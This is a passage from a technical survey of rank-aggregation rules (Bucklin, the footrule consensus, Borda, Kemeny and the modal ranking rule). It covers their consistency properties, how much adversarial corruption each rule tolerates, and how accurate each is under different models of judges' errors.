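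Bucklin is position-dominance consistent. If a dominates b, then a has a majority at every cutoff where b has one, so a's score cannot be higher than b's. If the scores are equal, a wins the tie because it has the larger count at the cutoff where both first reach a majority.

The rule uses only a small part of each row, however. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, study a weaker form of dominance, in which an item may tie its rival at some cutoffs. They show that scoring rules with strictly decreasing points always put the dominating item ahead if it leads at even one cutoff. Bucklin may leave the two tied. Suppose five judges rank ten items, and their positions for X and Y are as follows:

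| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

X and Y both have a median position of 3, and three judges put each item in the top three, so they tie under Bucklin. Borda gives X 37 points and Y 21.

### The most frequent position

A simpler rule sorts items by the position judges give them most often. Caragiannis and colleagues mention that this rule, which is outside the families they study, is also accurate in the limit under the Mallows model.

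Ranking by most frequent position does not respect position dominance. Suppose four judges submit ABC, two ACB, five BAC and two CAB. A has six first places to B's five, and all 13 judges put A in their top two, compared with nine for B. But seven judges put A second, so A's most frequent position is 2, while B's is 1. The rule therefore puts B first, although A also beats B 8 to 5 head to head.

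The claim of accuracy in the limit also needs a qualification, because some items can tie however many judges take part. With four items and φ = 0.9, a judge puts the truly second-best item first 26.2% of the time and second only 25.6% of the time. The best item's most frequent position is also first, so these two items tie, and so do the two worst. Both ties occur whenever φ is above about 0.755. The peak of a row is least informative for items in the middle of a noisy ranking, because their chances change only slightly from one position to the next and are often highest at an end. The rule can still succeed if it breaks these ties by some other count, but its success then depends on that count.

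### The footrule consensus

The *footrule consensus* is the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the submitted ones. Since the footrule adds up how far each item has moved, every item has a separate cost for each place in the final ranking. The cost of putting item a at place p is

W(a, p) = Σ X(a, r) · |r − p|,

where X(a, r) is the number of judges who put a at position r. For the eleven judges, the costs are:

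| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The task is then to give each item a different place so that the total penalty is as low as possible. This is the *assignment problem*, like giving each worker a different job as cheaply as possible, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. Here, B, A, C has the lowest total penalty, 8 + 7 + 7 = 22, followed by A, B, C with 10 + 7 + 7 = 24. The other four rankings total at least 28.

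An item's cost is lowest at its median position. If the items' medians fill the places from 1 to m, placing each item at its median gives the footrule consensus (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001, *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*). On this panel, A and B both have median 2 and no item has median 1, so one of them has to move up. Moving B adds 1 to the total cost and moving A adds 3, because more judges put B first.

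This comparison holds in general. Suppose a ranking has b at place p and a further down at place q. Swapping them changes the total cost by

−2 · Σ (judges with a in the top k − judges with b in the top k),

where the sum runs over the cutoffs k from p to q−1. If a position-dominates b, every term is positive and the swap reduces the cost. The footrule consensus is therefore position-dominance consistent.

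The formula also shows that the footrule consensus uses different cutoffs for different places, whereas a scoring rule weighs the cutoffs in the same way for every pair of items. The footrule consensus decides between places 4 and 5 by which items judges put in the top four, and between places 9 and 10 by which items they put in the top nine. These cutoffs are the most likely to separate the two items in a judge's ranking, so the rule avoids plurality's dependence on rare events. With ten items and φ = 1/2, a normal approximation suggests that the rule needs just under 80 judges for 95% accuracy, about the same as Borda.

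The footrule consensus is also a substitute for the Kemeny ranking, which is hard to compute. The footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall tau distance and at most twice it. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the footrule consensus has at most twice the smallest possible total Kendall tau distance from the judges' rankings.

### Why no rule can follow both positions and majorities

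Position dominance, Borda, Bucklin and the footrule consensus all return B, A, C on the eleven-judge panel. But the pairwise majorities support a different order:

| Pair | Judges for the first item | Judges for the second item |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 5 |
| A and C | 6 | 5 |
| B and C | 9 | 2 |

All three pairwise majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. A pairwise-majority consistent rule must return that ranking, while a position-dominance consistent rule must return B, A, C. Caragiannis and colleagues use this panel to prove that no rule can belong to both families. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because a rule in either family must return its required ranking with certainty.

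The conflict arises because three of the five judges who prefer B to A rank C between the two, while none of the six who prefer A to B do. The five therefore place A and B further apart on average than the other six do, so B has the better average position even though more judges prefer A.

Removing C makes the conflict disappear. Six judges then rank A first and five rank B first, so A now position-dominates B. Removing an item can therefore reverse position dominance between two others, though it never changes the majority between them. Fioravanti and colleagues give a smaller example, with two judges whose rankings are ABC and BCA. Under their weaker form of dominance, B is ahead of A, but the two are level once C is removed.

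Which answer is more likely to be correct depends on the assumed distribution of the judges' errors. If φ = 0.5 and both rankings were equally likely beforehand, A, B, C is twice as probable as B, A, C under the Mallows model. Under the footrule model, B, A, C is four times as probable as A, B, C. Under the Spearman model, which squares the differences in position, B, A, C is 16 times as probable.

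A stronger condition ensures that the two families agree. Fioravanti and colleagues describe *swap dominance*, in which every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. This implies both a pairwise majority for a and the weaker form of position dominance. The Mallows probabilities satisfy it, so the two families agree there. The eleven judges violate it because three submitted BCA and nobody submitted ACB.

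One can also correct a positional rule's ranking to follow the majorities. Dwork and colleagues propose *local Kemenization*, which inserts the items of an initial ranking one by one and moves each up past the item above it as long as a majority prefers it. Starting from B, A, C, the procedure moves A past B, because six judges prefer A, and returns A, B, C. It is fast, unlike finding a full Kemeny ranking, but the result no longer respects position dominance.

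### Treating a position as uncertain

The rules so far take each reported position as given. *Stochastic Rank Aggregation* (Niu, Lan and colleagues, 2013) replaces each position with a probability distribution. The authors were working on web search, where each search engine returns only some of the documents, so a document's place in one list is a poor guide to its place among all the documents.

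They build the distribution separately for each list and item. An item starts with rank 0, the best possible. The method then adds the other items one at a time. Each rival pushes the item down one place with probability p and leaves it where it is with probability 1−p, so the chance of rank r after adding a rival is

(previous chance of r−1) · p + (previous chance of r) · (1−p).

If the list does not contain both items, p is 1/2. Otherwise p depends on their order and how far apart they are. The method then calculates the item's expected points under this distribution and sums them across lists.

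Suppose three lists contain only AB, BC and CD, and the true order is A, B, C, D. A Borda count that gives nothing for missing items puts B and C ahead of A, because each appears twice. If missing comparisons instead count as half a win and each listed comparison as 75% certain, A comes first with 4.75 expected wins, followed by B and C with 4.5 each and D with 4.25.

Niu and colleagues tested the method on two collections of search results, one with 1,692 queries and the other with 784. Queries had more than 20 input lists on average, and human assessors had graded the documents for relevance. The table shows a standard measure of the quality of the top five results, where 1 is perfect.

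| Method | Larger collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.233 | 0.405 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.317 | 0.424 |
| Best rival method, based on pairwise preferences | 0.399 | 0.428 |
| Expected Borda | 0.418 | 0.452 |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.420 | 0.451 |

The reciprocal rank method gives points that fall quickly at first and then more slowly, like a flatter version of the harmonic rule. On the larger collection, taking expectations improved Borda by 80%. The new methods also kept their lead when the researchers used only 5 to 20 randomly chosen lists.

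These gains probably arise because both methods treat a missing comparison as a coin toss rather than a loss. They are probably not due to the shape of the distribution. An item's expected rank is the sum of its chances of losing to each rival, so expected Borda needs only those chances. Expected reciprocal rank uses the full distribution but scored almost the same. The methods' formula for listed pairs is hard to justify. In a list of ten items, it gives the higher of two neighbors a 90% chance of being better, but gives an item five places above another only a 50% chance.

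### One wild judge

With complete rankings, the main argument for using the middle of the distribution is that extreme positions affect it less. Suppose four of five judges put X first, the fifth puts X tenth, and all five put Y second.

| | Positions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sorting by mean position, as Borda does, puts Y ahead, but sorting by median puts X ahead, as does the majority of judges. The fifth judge could rank X third or thousandth without changing the median, and it would take three such judges to change it.

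Dwork and colleagues considered a similar case when combining search engine rankings. They call a page spam if an engine ranks it much higher than typical users would. If fewer than half of the engines make this error, a majority still ranks the good pages above the spam. A rule that follows majority preferences between groups of pages then puts the spam at the bottom, however high the other engines ranked it. If most engines make the error, no way of combining their rankings can help.

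This resistance is a drawback when the extreme positions are honest. If two of the five judges put X tenth because they noticed a serious flaw, X still ranks first by median, just as it would if they had put X third.

Medians also produce many ties. With four items and φ = 0.9, the two best items both have median 2 and the two worst both have median 3, even with unlimited judges. Bucklin's second step and the footrule's assignment of places can resolve such ties, but only by using more of the row. Even the footrule can still leave ties, as it does on the skating panel.

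### How many corrupted rankings change the result?

If the error model is known, one can calculate how many bad rankings each rule tolerates. Suppose a very large panel's rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = 1/2, and item a is immediately above item b in the true ranking. An adversary replaces a randomly chosen share of the judges with judges who all put b first and a last.

For most of the rules, the calculation has the same form. Suppose an honest judge contributes g on average to a's lead over b, while a corrupted judge reduces the lead by G. The lead disappears when the corrupted share reaches

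g / (g + G).

For a pairwise majority, g is 1/3 and G is 1, so the share is 25%. For Borda with ten items, g is about 0.66 for the two best items, but G is 9, because a corrupted judge can put them nine places apart. For the footrule consensus, the lead is the difference between the two items' counts at the cutoff between their places. In the middle of the ranking, an honest judge adds about 0.22 to this lead and a corrupted judge subtracts 1. Bucklin requires a separate calculation because its score can jump from one cutoff to another. The table gives the share needed to reverse the most vulnerable pair of neighbors.

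| Rule | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny and other rules that follow majorities | 25% | 25% |
| Footrule consensus | 18% | 18% |
| Bucklin | 15% | 15% |
| Borda | 7% | 0.7% |
| Plurality | 0.1% | almost none |

Borda tolerates less corruption as items are added, because each corrupted judge can do more damage while the lead produced by honest judges stays about the same. Under the footrule consensus and Bucklin, one judge can change a count at any cutoff by at most 1, however many items there are. The footrule consensus therefore tolerates more than twice as much corruption as Borda with ten items, and it needs no more honest judges to recover the ranking than Borda does.

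These figures assume that the honest judges are fairly consistent and that the adversary replaces judges at random. For rules that follow majorities, the share of judges the adversary must replace is (1−φ)/2, which falls to 5% at φ = 0.9. If the adversary can choose which judges to replace, it can target those who prefer a to b, and replacing 17% is enough to reverse the majority at φ = 1/2.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* gives a more general guarantee for any rule that averages a numerical summary of the judges' rankings and then sorts the items by that average, including Borda and Copeland's method. Corrupted rankings can change the result only if they move the average far enough to produce a different order. The rule is certain to tolerate a share of corrupted rankings equal to the smallest distance the average must move to change the order, divided by the farthest that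 corruption can move it. Under the Mallows model, this guaranteed share shrinks like 1/m for Copeland and 1/m^(3/2) for Borda.

With ten items and φ = 1/2, both rules are guaranteed to tolerate about 1.2% corrupted judges. Copeland actually tolerates 17%, regardless of the number of items, even when the adversary chooses which judges to corrupt. The guarantee is much lower because it allows for a corrupted judge changing all 45 pairwise comparisons at once, although only one of them matters for reversing a pair of neighbors.

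The same paper tested the two rules on 3,000 simulated voters ranking seven items, with φ = 0.6. Each voter repeatedly averaged its estimates with those of others in a network, with no central office. Between 1% and 45% of the voters were corrupted and submitted the true ranking in reverse. In the early rounds, Copeland broke down at lower levels of corruption than Borda, but it made smaller errors as the corruption spread through the network.

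A calculation that assumes unlimited judges and omits the network produces a similar pattern. At 20% corruption, reversed rankings start to overturn the majorities between items adjacent in the true ranking. Majorities between items further apart withstand more corruption, and the one between the best and worst items holds until about 45%. The Borda order is unchanged up to about 35% but completely reversed by 38%.

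The paper calls the reversed ranking the worst case, which is true for majorities but not for Borda. Reversal leaves neighbors in the true ranking only one place apart, so a corrupted judge uses little of the influence that Borda allows. If the corrupted judges instead put one item first and its better neighbor last, about 8% of them would be enough to swap the two. The experiment therefore makes Borda look safer than it is against an adversary who understands the rule.

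All of these rules are most fragile when two items are nearly level, and Goibert and colleagues suggest allowing ties in such cases. They start from the Kemeny ranking and merge items into a tied group if the judges are almost evenly split on every pair in the group. In one of their examples, 52% of the judges prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to D, but 70% prefer B to D, so the method can tie B with C, or C with D, but should not tie all three.

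In experiments with four items, allowing ties made the result much harder to change when two neighboring rankings had almost equal support. The result's average distance from the submitted rankings barely increased. Allowing ties made no difference when almost all the judges agreed or when the rankings were almost evenly spread. The threshold for a tie is a matter of judgment. If it is loose enough to put every item in one group, no adversary can change the result, but the result doesn't distinguish between the items.

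## When errors do not follow the assumed pattern

Estimates of how many judges a rule needs depend on the formula chosen for the judges' errors. Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) also ask which rules are accurate in the limit, meaning that with enough judges they are almost certain to return the true ranking, whatever it is.

As judges are added, the share who submit each ranking approaches that ranking's probability. One can therefore usually test a rule by applying it to the probabilities and checking whether it returns the true ranking without a tie.

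Accuracy in the limit is easy to achieve under the Mallows model alone, so Caragiannis and colleagues require it under whole families of error models. An error model is *monotone* in a distance if rankings closer to the truth are more probable than rankings further away, and rankings at the same distance are equally probable. The Mallows model is monotone in the Kendall tau distance, but other monotone models don't need probabilities that fall by a constant factor with each additional reversed pair. With three items, a judge might submit the true ranking 20% of the time, each ranking with one reversed pair 19% of the time, each ranking with two reversed pairs 18% of the time, and the complete reversal 6% of the time. This model is monotone, even though no value of φ produces these probabilities.

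*Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) applies the same two definitions to panels that choose a set of items instead of ranking them.

### Distances that keep the common rules accurate

Any monotone model is equivalent to choosing a maximum distance at random, then choosing uniformly among the rankings within that distance of the truth. For example, the Mallows model with three items and φ = 1/2 results from choosing maximum distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/21, 6/21, 5/21 and 6/21. The next table counts how the rankings within each distance of A, B, C order each pair.

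| Maximum distance | Rankings | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 to 3 | 3 to 3 | 3 to 3 |

No row has more rankings that reverse the pair's true order than rankings that keep it. A distance is *majority-concentric* if this holds for every pair, every maximum distance and every true ranking. A monotone model then strictly favors the true order, because it mixes the rows and always gives some weight to the one that contains only the true ranking. If the reversed order is more common in some row, a model that nearly always chooses that row produces a wrong majority. Caragiannis and colleagues conclude that all pairwise-majority consistent rules are accurate under every model monotone in a given distance if and only if that distance is majority-concentric.

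A matching result holds for rules that respect position dominance. The relevant count is the number of rankings within a given distance of the true ranking that put an item in the top k. A distance is *position-concentric* if, for every cutoff k below m, a truly better item never has a lower count than a worse one and has a higher count at some maximum distance. The last condition is necessary because the true ranking alone doesn't separate two items on the same side of the cutoff.

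Three common distances satisfy both conditions: Kendall tau, the footrule, and the *maximum displacement*, which is the largest number of places any item has moved. The proof takes a ranking with two items in the right order and swaps them. The swap never brings the ranking closer to the truth under any of the three distances, though it may leave the distance unchanged. For example, B, C, A and C, B, A both have a footrule distance of 4 from A, B, C. Every ranking with a pair in the right order therefore has a partner with that pair reversed, and the partner is at least as far from the truth. The swap always increases the Spearman distance, which therefore also satisfies both conditions.

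Under models monotone in any of these distances, Kemeny, Copeland, Bucklin and every positional scoring rule, even plurality, find the true ranking eventually.

Under some other distances, plurality cannot recover the full ranking. The *Cayley distance* is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into another, where each swap can exchange any two items. If the truth is ABC, then ACB, BAC and CBA are each one swap away, while BCA and CAB are two swaps away. B and C each come first in one ranking at each of these distances, so they have the same chance of first place and plurality can never tell them apart. The *Hamming distance*, which counts the positions where two rankings differ, leads to the same problem. With three items, Borda and pairwise majorities still recover the truth under both distances.

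### The modal ranking rule

In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis and colleagues look for rules that are accurate under every monotone model for every distance. These models have little in common except that the true ranking, which is at distance 0 from itself, is more probable than any single wrong one. With enough judges, the true ranking therefore becomes the most frequent. The *modal ranking rule* meets the requirement because it returns the complete ranking that judges submit most often.

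They also prove that no other rule in a very large class has this property. The class has three parts:

- *Generalized scoring rules with no holes.* A generalized scoring rule turns each judge's ranking into a list of numbers, adds up the lists, and bases its result only on which totals are larger than which. It has a hole if it returns one ranking for essentially all profiles around a given profile but doesn't return that ranking for the profile itself.
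- *Pairwise-majority consistent rules.*
- *Position-dominance consistent rules.*

Positional scoring rules, Kemeny, Copeland, Bucklin, ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting are all generalized scoring rules with no holes, provided every tied option has some chance of winning the tie. The theorem requires at least three items, since with two items the most frequent ranking is the majority's. It does not cover what a rule should do when two rankings are equally frequent, because such ties become vanishingly rare under these models.

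The nine-judge skating panel illustrates the proof for generalized scoring rules. Four judges submitted A, B, C, three submitted B, C, A and two submitted C, B, A. Here, the distance between two different rankings is the difference in how many judges submitted them, or 1 if equally many did. A, B, C is therefore at distance 1 from B, C, A, 2 from C, B, A, and 4 from each of the three rankings no judge submitted. If A, B, C is the true ranking and judges submit it with probability 4/9, B, C, A with probability 3/9, C, B, A with probability 2/9 and the others with probability 0, then closer rankings are more probable, so the model is monotone.

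As panels drawn from this model grow larger, their shares of the three rankings scatter around 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 in every direction. A generalized scoring rule divides the possible shares into regions with flat boundaries and gives one answer in each region. Every region that touches the original shares keeps a positive chance of containing a panel's shares, however large the panel is. A rule that is accurate in the limit must therefore return A, B, C in all of these regions. If it has no holes, it must also return A, B, C for the original nine judges.

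The same construction works for any profile with a single most frequent ranking, so the rule has to be the modal ranking rule. For the skating panel, Kemeny returns B, C, A and Borda returns B, A, C, so both rules fail under this model.

### An error pattern that defeats majorities and points

Caragiannis and colleagues use a different set of errors to rule out the other two families. Suppose the true ranking is B, A, C. Judges submit the true ranking with probability 4/9, the ranking A, B, C with probability 3/9, and the ranking A, C, B with probability 2/9. The table gives the result for nine judges whose rankings occur in exactly these proportions.

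| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Places in the top two | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Borda score | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every row gives the order A, B, C. Five judges in nine put A above B, so pairwise-majority consistent rules put A first. A also leads at both cutoffs, so position-dominance consistent rules put A first too, as does instant-runoff voting. Only the mode gives the correct ranking. The proof for position dominance uses the same idea with four or more items, but needs slightly different probabilities to avoid ties.

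Adding judges makes a majority more likely to wrongly prefer A to B, from about 87% of the time with 101 judges to 99.98% with 1,001. But with 1,001 judges, the mode is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Errors like these could come from a shared misconception. Most judges overrate A but disagree about the order of the other two items, while the judges who know the answer all submit the same ranking. Majorities and points count the misled judges' votes for A together, whereas the mode splits them between two rankings. The mode's success therefore depends on how the misled judges divide. If all five submitted A, B, C, the mode would be wrong too.

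### Is the pattern contrived?

The distance in this proof was built to make the example work, and a reader could naturally object that nobody would measure errors that way. When the true ranking is B, A, C, the proof puts the ranking A, B, C at distance 1, the ranking A, C, B at distance 2, and the other three rankings at distance 3. The distance between any two of these five rankings is the sum of their distances from B, A, C, as if every route between them passed through B, A, C.

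This distance does not treat all items alike, so it is not *neutral*. A distance is neutral if renaming the items in both rankings never changes it. Caragiannis and colleagues assume neutrality in their 2015 paper and call the assumption standard, but the modal ranking theorem does not require it.

The example violates neutrality. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A turns the ranking A, C, B into B, A, C and the ranking B, A, C into C, B, A. Under a neutral distance, A, C, B and C, B, A must be equally far from B, A, C. A monotone model must then make them equally probable, but in the example their probabilities are 2/9 and 0.

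The objection therefore succeeds against this particular example, but not against the general point. Consider a distance under which every ranking of three items is at distance 1 from its own reversal and from the ranking that swaps its top two items, and at distance 2 from all others. This distance is neutral. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, because any detour has a length of at least 2. If the truth is A, B, C, the following probabilities are monotone in it:

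| Submitted ranking | Probability | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | No mistake |
| B, A, C | 30% | The judge confuses the top two |
| C, B, A | 30% | The judge lists the items from worst to best |

Here, 60% of judges put B above A, 70% put A above C and 70% put B above C. Pairwise majorities therefore give the wrong order, B, A, C. Borda scores give the same order, with 13 points for B, 11 for A and 6 for C per ten judges, while the mode again gives the correct order.

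These errors are unusual, but people do sometimes fill in a form upside down. An organizer who suspected this would do better to look for and correct reversed rankings than to switch to the mode. The example also shows why the condition on distances matters. Only three rankings are within distance 1 of A, B, C, and two of them put B above A, so the distance is not majority-concentric.

The proof of the uniqueness theorem doesn't show that the mode is the only robust rule when distances must be neutral. It builds a distance from the counts in a particular profile, and such a distance usually treats items differently.

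### What the mode costs

The modal ranking rule ignores how similar the rankings are. A judge who reverses one pair of neighbors provides good evidence about all the other pairs, but the rule treats that ranking as simply different from the true one.

With few judges or many items, hardly any judges submit the same ranking. In the ten-item example with φ = 1/2, only one submission in 296 is the true ranking. Each of the nine rankings that differ from it by one swap of neighbors is half as common, at one in 592. On a panel of 100 judges, there is a 71% chance that nobody submits the true ranking. In about half of such panels, no two judges submit the same ranking, so all 100 submissions tie for the mode.

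The mode has to distinguish the true ranking from those nine close competitors by counting how many judges submit each one, and very few judges submit any given ranking. A calculation that treats the counts as independent suggests that the mode needs roughly 10,000 judges for 95% accuracy, about as many as plurality, while Kemeny needs 55 and Borda 80. Each additional item halves the share of perfect rankings and so roughly doubles the number of judges the mode needs, which reaches about 11 million with 20 items. The mode is more practical with very short lists. With four items and φ = 1/2, one judge in five submits the true ranking, and about 120 judges are enough.

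Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is of little use unless there are far more judges than items. Their example is a company that asks millions of fans to rank a few product prototypes.

The mode can also rank an item lower because judges ranked it higher. Suppose four judges submit B, A, C and three submit C, B, A. The mode is B, A, C. If two of the four judges move A to the top and submit A, B, C, the mode becomes C, B, A, and A falls from second place to last. Caragiannis and colleagues reply that rules against such behavior were designed for subjective opinions and notions of fairness, not for estimating a fact. The behavior does follow from their assumptions, but it would be hard to explain to the people being ranked.

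### Simulations of three error patterns

*Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics* (Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues, 2017) tested how the pattern of errors affects several rules on panels of realistic size. Simulated judges, in panels of 5 to 100, each ranked four items, so there were 24 possible rankings. Each judge had a 10% chance of submitting the true ranking. The simulations differed only in how the remaining 90% was distributed among the other 23 rankings.

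| Pattern of errors | True ranking | Each ranking one swap away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rankings one swap away | 10% | 30% | Averaging is best; the mode falls to nearly zero |
| Probability proportional to 1/distance | 10% | 9.5% | Averaging at least matches the costlier rules; the mode stays low |
| All wrong rankings equally likely | 10% | 3.9% | The mode is best; averaging is worst |

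Averaging here means sorting by average position, as Borda does. The rules that take more computation, such as the Kemeny rule and the footrule consensus, minimize the total distance to the submitted rankings.

When every error is a single adjacent swap, each of the three wrong rankings is three times as common as the true one. The mode therefore almost always returns a wrong ranking, and adding judges makes this more certain. The model is not monotone, so the theorem about the mode doesn't apply. The errors are still very mild, because no judge gets more than one of the six pairs wrong.

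Averaging works well here because it uses the distances between items in a judge's ranking, which are informative and which a majority count ignores. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. A judge who mistakenly swaps A and B puts C two places below B instead of one. Mistakes about other pairs tend to push B and C further apart in the right direction.

The 1/distance pattern is monotone, so the mode is guaranteed to find the true ranking with enough judges. But judges report the true ranking only half a percentage point more often than each of its three nearest competitors. Telling them apart reliably would take tens of thousands of judges, which is why the mode's accuracy did not improve as the panel grew to 100.

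If all wrong rankings are equally likely, a ranking one swap from the true one is no more common than the true one reversed. The true ranking is about two and a half times as common as any other, so it is easy to identify by taking the mode. The other rules stayed below 50% accuracy even with 100 judges. Averaging positions, as Borda does, is affected most because a mistaken judge places the items at random, often far apart, and Borda gives these large gaps extra weight. Borda needs about 3.3 times as many judges as a majority count to order two neighbors in this model.

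Volzhanin and colleagues conclude that the rules requiring more computation offer little benefit, and that the choice between averaging and the mode depends on the errors. Their tests support this for four items and judges who rarely submit the true ranking. They report that when judges submit the true ranking more than about 20% of the time, every method quickly approaches perfect accuracy.

Real judges who know something about the items probably make small errors more often than large ones, which favors averaging. The equal-errors pattern better describes a crowd in which a few people know the answer and everyone else guesses.

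### A limit on the total error

Accuracy in the limit requires many judges and a probability model of their errors. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016) drop both requirements in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*. They assume only that the submitted rankings are, on average, at most a distance t from the truth. Within that bound, the errors may fall in the worst possible places, as in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a receiver has to recover a message from several damaged copies. Liu and Moitra call this kind of analysis model-free.

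Suppose the organizers know that the nine skating judges got at most 12 pairs wrong in total, so t = 4/3. Only three rankings have a total Kendall tau distance of 12 or less from the submitted ones:

| Possible true ranking | Total distance | Largest distance to another possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 10 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 11 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 12 | 2 |

The worst-case rule picks the ranking that minimizes its largest distance from any possible true ranking. Here it returns B, A, C, which has at most one pair wrong. This is the Borda ranking, although the Kemeny ranking is closer to the judges' rankings.

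The worst-case rule's answer is never more than 2t from the truth. If two rankings are both possible, each is at most t from the submitted rankings on average, so they are at most 2t from each other. The bound holds for any number of judges and any distance metric.

For common distances, including Kendall tau and the footrule, no rule can guarantee much less than 2t for many values of t, especially when the number of judges is even. If half of the judges submit A, B, C and half submit C, B, A, every possible ranking has an average Kendall tau distance of exactly 1.5 pairs from the submitted rankings. The truth might then be the reverse of whatever ranking the rule returns, which is three pairs, or 2t, away.

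The worst-case rule requires an estimate of t. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if the organizers' estimate is too small, the result is still at most 4t from the truth, where t is the correct limit. The Kemeny rule doesn't require t and stays within 2t of the truth. Its ranking is at least as close to the submitted rankings as the truth is, so it is always among the possible truths.

Elementary arguments give guarantees for other rules under the Kendall tau distance:

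| Rule | Most pairs it can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Worst-case rule with the correct t | 2t |
| Kemeny | 2t |
| Other rules that follow majorities, when there are no ties or cycles | 2t |
| Submitted ranking closest to all the others | 3t |
| Footrule consensus | 3t |
| Borda | 4t |
| Plurality and the mode | No fixed multiple of t |

For rules that follow majorities, this follows from counting the mistakes. The judges make at most nt pairwise mistakes in total, and each wrong majority requires more than n/2 of them. So if the judges make any mistakes, fewer than 2t majorities can be wrong.

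For Borda, the gaps between the items' average and true positions sum to at most the average footrule distance, which is at most 2t. Sorting the items by average position gives a ranking whose positions are at least as close to these averages, in total, as the true positions are. The Borda ranking is therefore at most 4t from the truth in footrule distance. It also reverses at most 4t pairs, because the number of reversed pairs never exceeds the footrule distance.

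Plurality has no such guarantee because it can't order the items below the best one even when t = 0 and every judge submits the true ranking.

The mode can fail badly even when nearly all the judges are good. Suppose 100 judges rank ten items. Ninety-eight of them submit rankings that are all different, each with at most three pairs wrong, and the other two submit the exact reverse of the true ranking. The judges get about three of the 45 pairs wrong on average, but the reversed ranking is the only one submitted twice, so the mode gets all 45 wrong.

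A worst-case guarantee must hold even when errors don't cancel. With ten items and φ = 1/2, the guarantee for Kemeny allows about 14 wrong pairs, although Kemeny usually gets every pair right with 55 independent judges who follow the Mallows model. The guarantee is therefore most useful for small panels or when the organizers suspect that judges err in the same direction.

### Judges who influence one another

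Judges often make similar mistakes because they talk to each other. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka model a panel in which connected judges talk in pairs. Each conversation produces an estimate of every item's quality, drawn from a normal distribution centered on the item's true quality. Each judge then ranks the items by a weighted average of the estimates from their conversations. Two judges who have talked share an estimate, so their errors are correlated. The organizer sees only the rankings and doesn't know who talked to whom.

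Correlation does little harm in this model, as long as judges with many conversations don't rely too heavily on any single conversation. Judges with few conversations share errors with only a few others, while a judge with many may influence a large part of the panel but has averaged so many independent estimates that the resulting ranking is almost certainly correct.

What matters more is whether all items are equally hard to assess:

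| Rule | Equally hard items | Items that differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that follow majorities | Accurate in the limit | Accurate in the limit |
| Borda | Accurate in the limit | Can fail |
| Mode | Accurate in the limit | Can fail |
| Plurality | Can fail | Can fail |

Plurality can fail even when nearly every judge is right. Suppose all judges but one talk to each other and submit A, B, C, while the remaining judge has a single conversation and submits C, A, B. C then has one first-place vote and B has none, so plurality ranks C above B.

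Majorities still tend to favor the better item when some items are harder to judge than others, because the difference between two normal estimates is itself normal and centered on the true difference. The better item therefore ranks higher more than half the time, however unreliable either estimate is.

Procaccia and colleagues give an example where Borda fails. Items A, B and C have true qualities of 9, 7 and 3. Estimates of A have a standard deviation of 17, compared with 2 for B and 1 for C. Judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 64% of the time and B to C 96% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But the expected Borda scores are 1.18 for A, 1.42 for B and 0.40 for C, which puts B first. Because A is hard to assess, most judges put it either first or last. When A is first, it is usually one place above B, but when it is last, it is usually two places below B.

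The mode, or most common ranking, fails when A, B and C have qualities of 9, 6 and 5 and judges' estimates of them have standard deviations of 18, 20 and 10. Estimates of C vary least, so C often lands in the middle. Judges submit A, C, B about 24% of the time and the true ranking, A, B, C, only about 17% of the time.

Neither failure is due to correlation between judges. In both examples, one central judge talks to all the others, who don't talk to each other, so the other judges' rankings are independent. Borda and the mode would fail in the same way if none of the judges talked to each other, as long as some items were much harder to assess than others.

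The results for majorities depend on how influence works. If judges form opinions before they talk, and everyone then copies one central judge, all the copied rankings contain the same mistakes. No rule that treats judges equally can correct those mistakes, however many judges there are. In one version of this case, the central judge listens to everyone before submitting a ranking, so that ranking averages many independent opinions. An organizer who knew the network could then recover the truth by using that ranking alone.

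## When the judges' true rankings differ

In most of the models so far, every judge tries to report the same true ranking. If the rankings are preferences, each judge has their own true ranking, and no single order is correct. Errors still matter because the organizer may see only a noisy copy of each judge's ranking. One sensible aim is then to choose a *stable* rule, which usually gives the same result on the noisy copies as it would on the true rankings.

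### Predicting how people would vote

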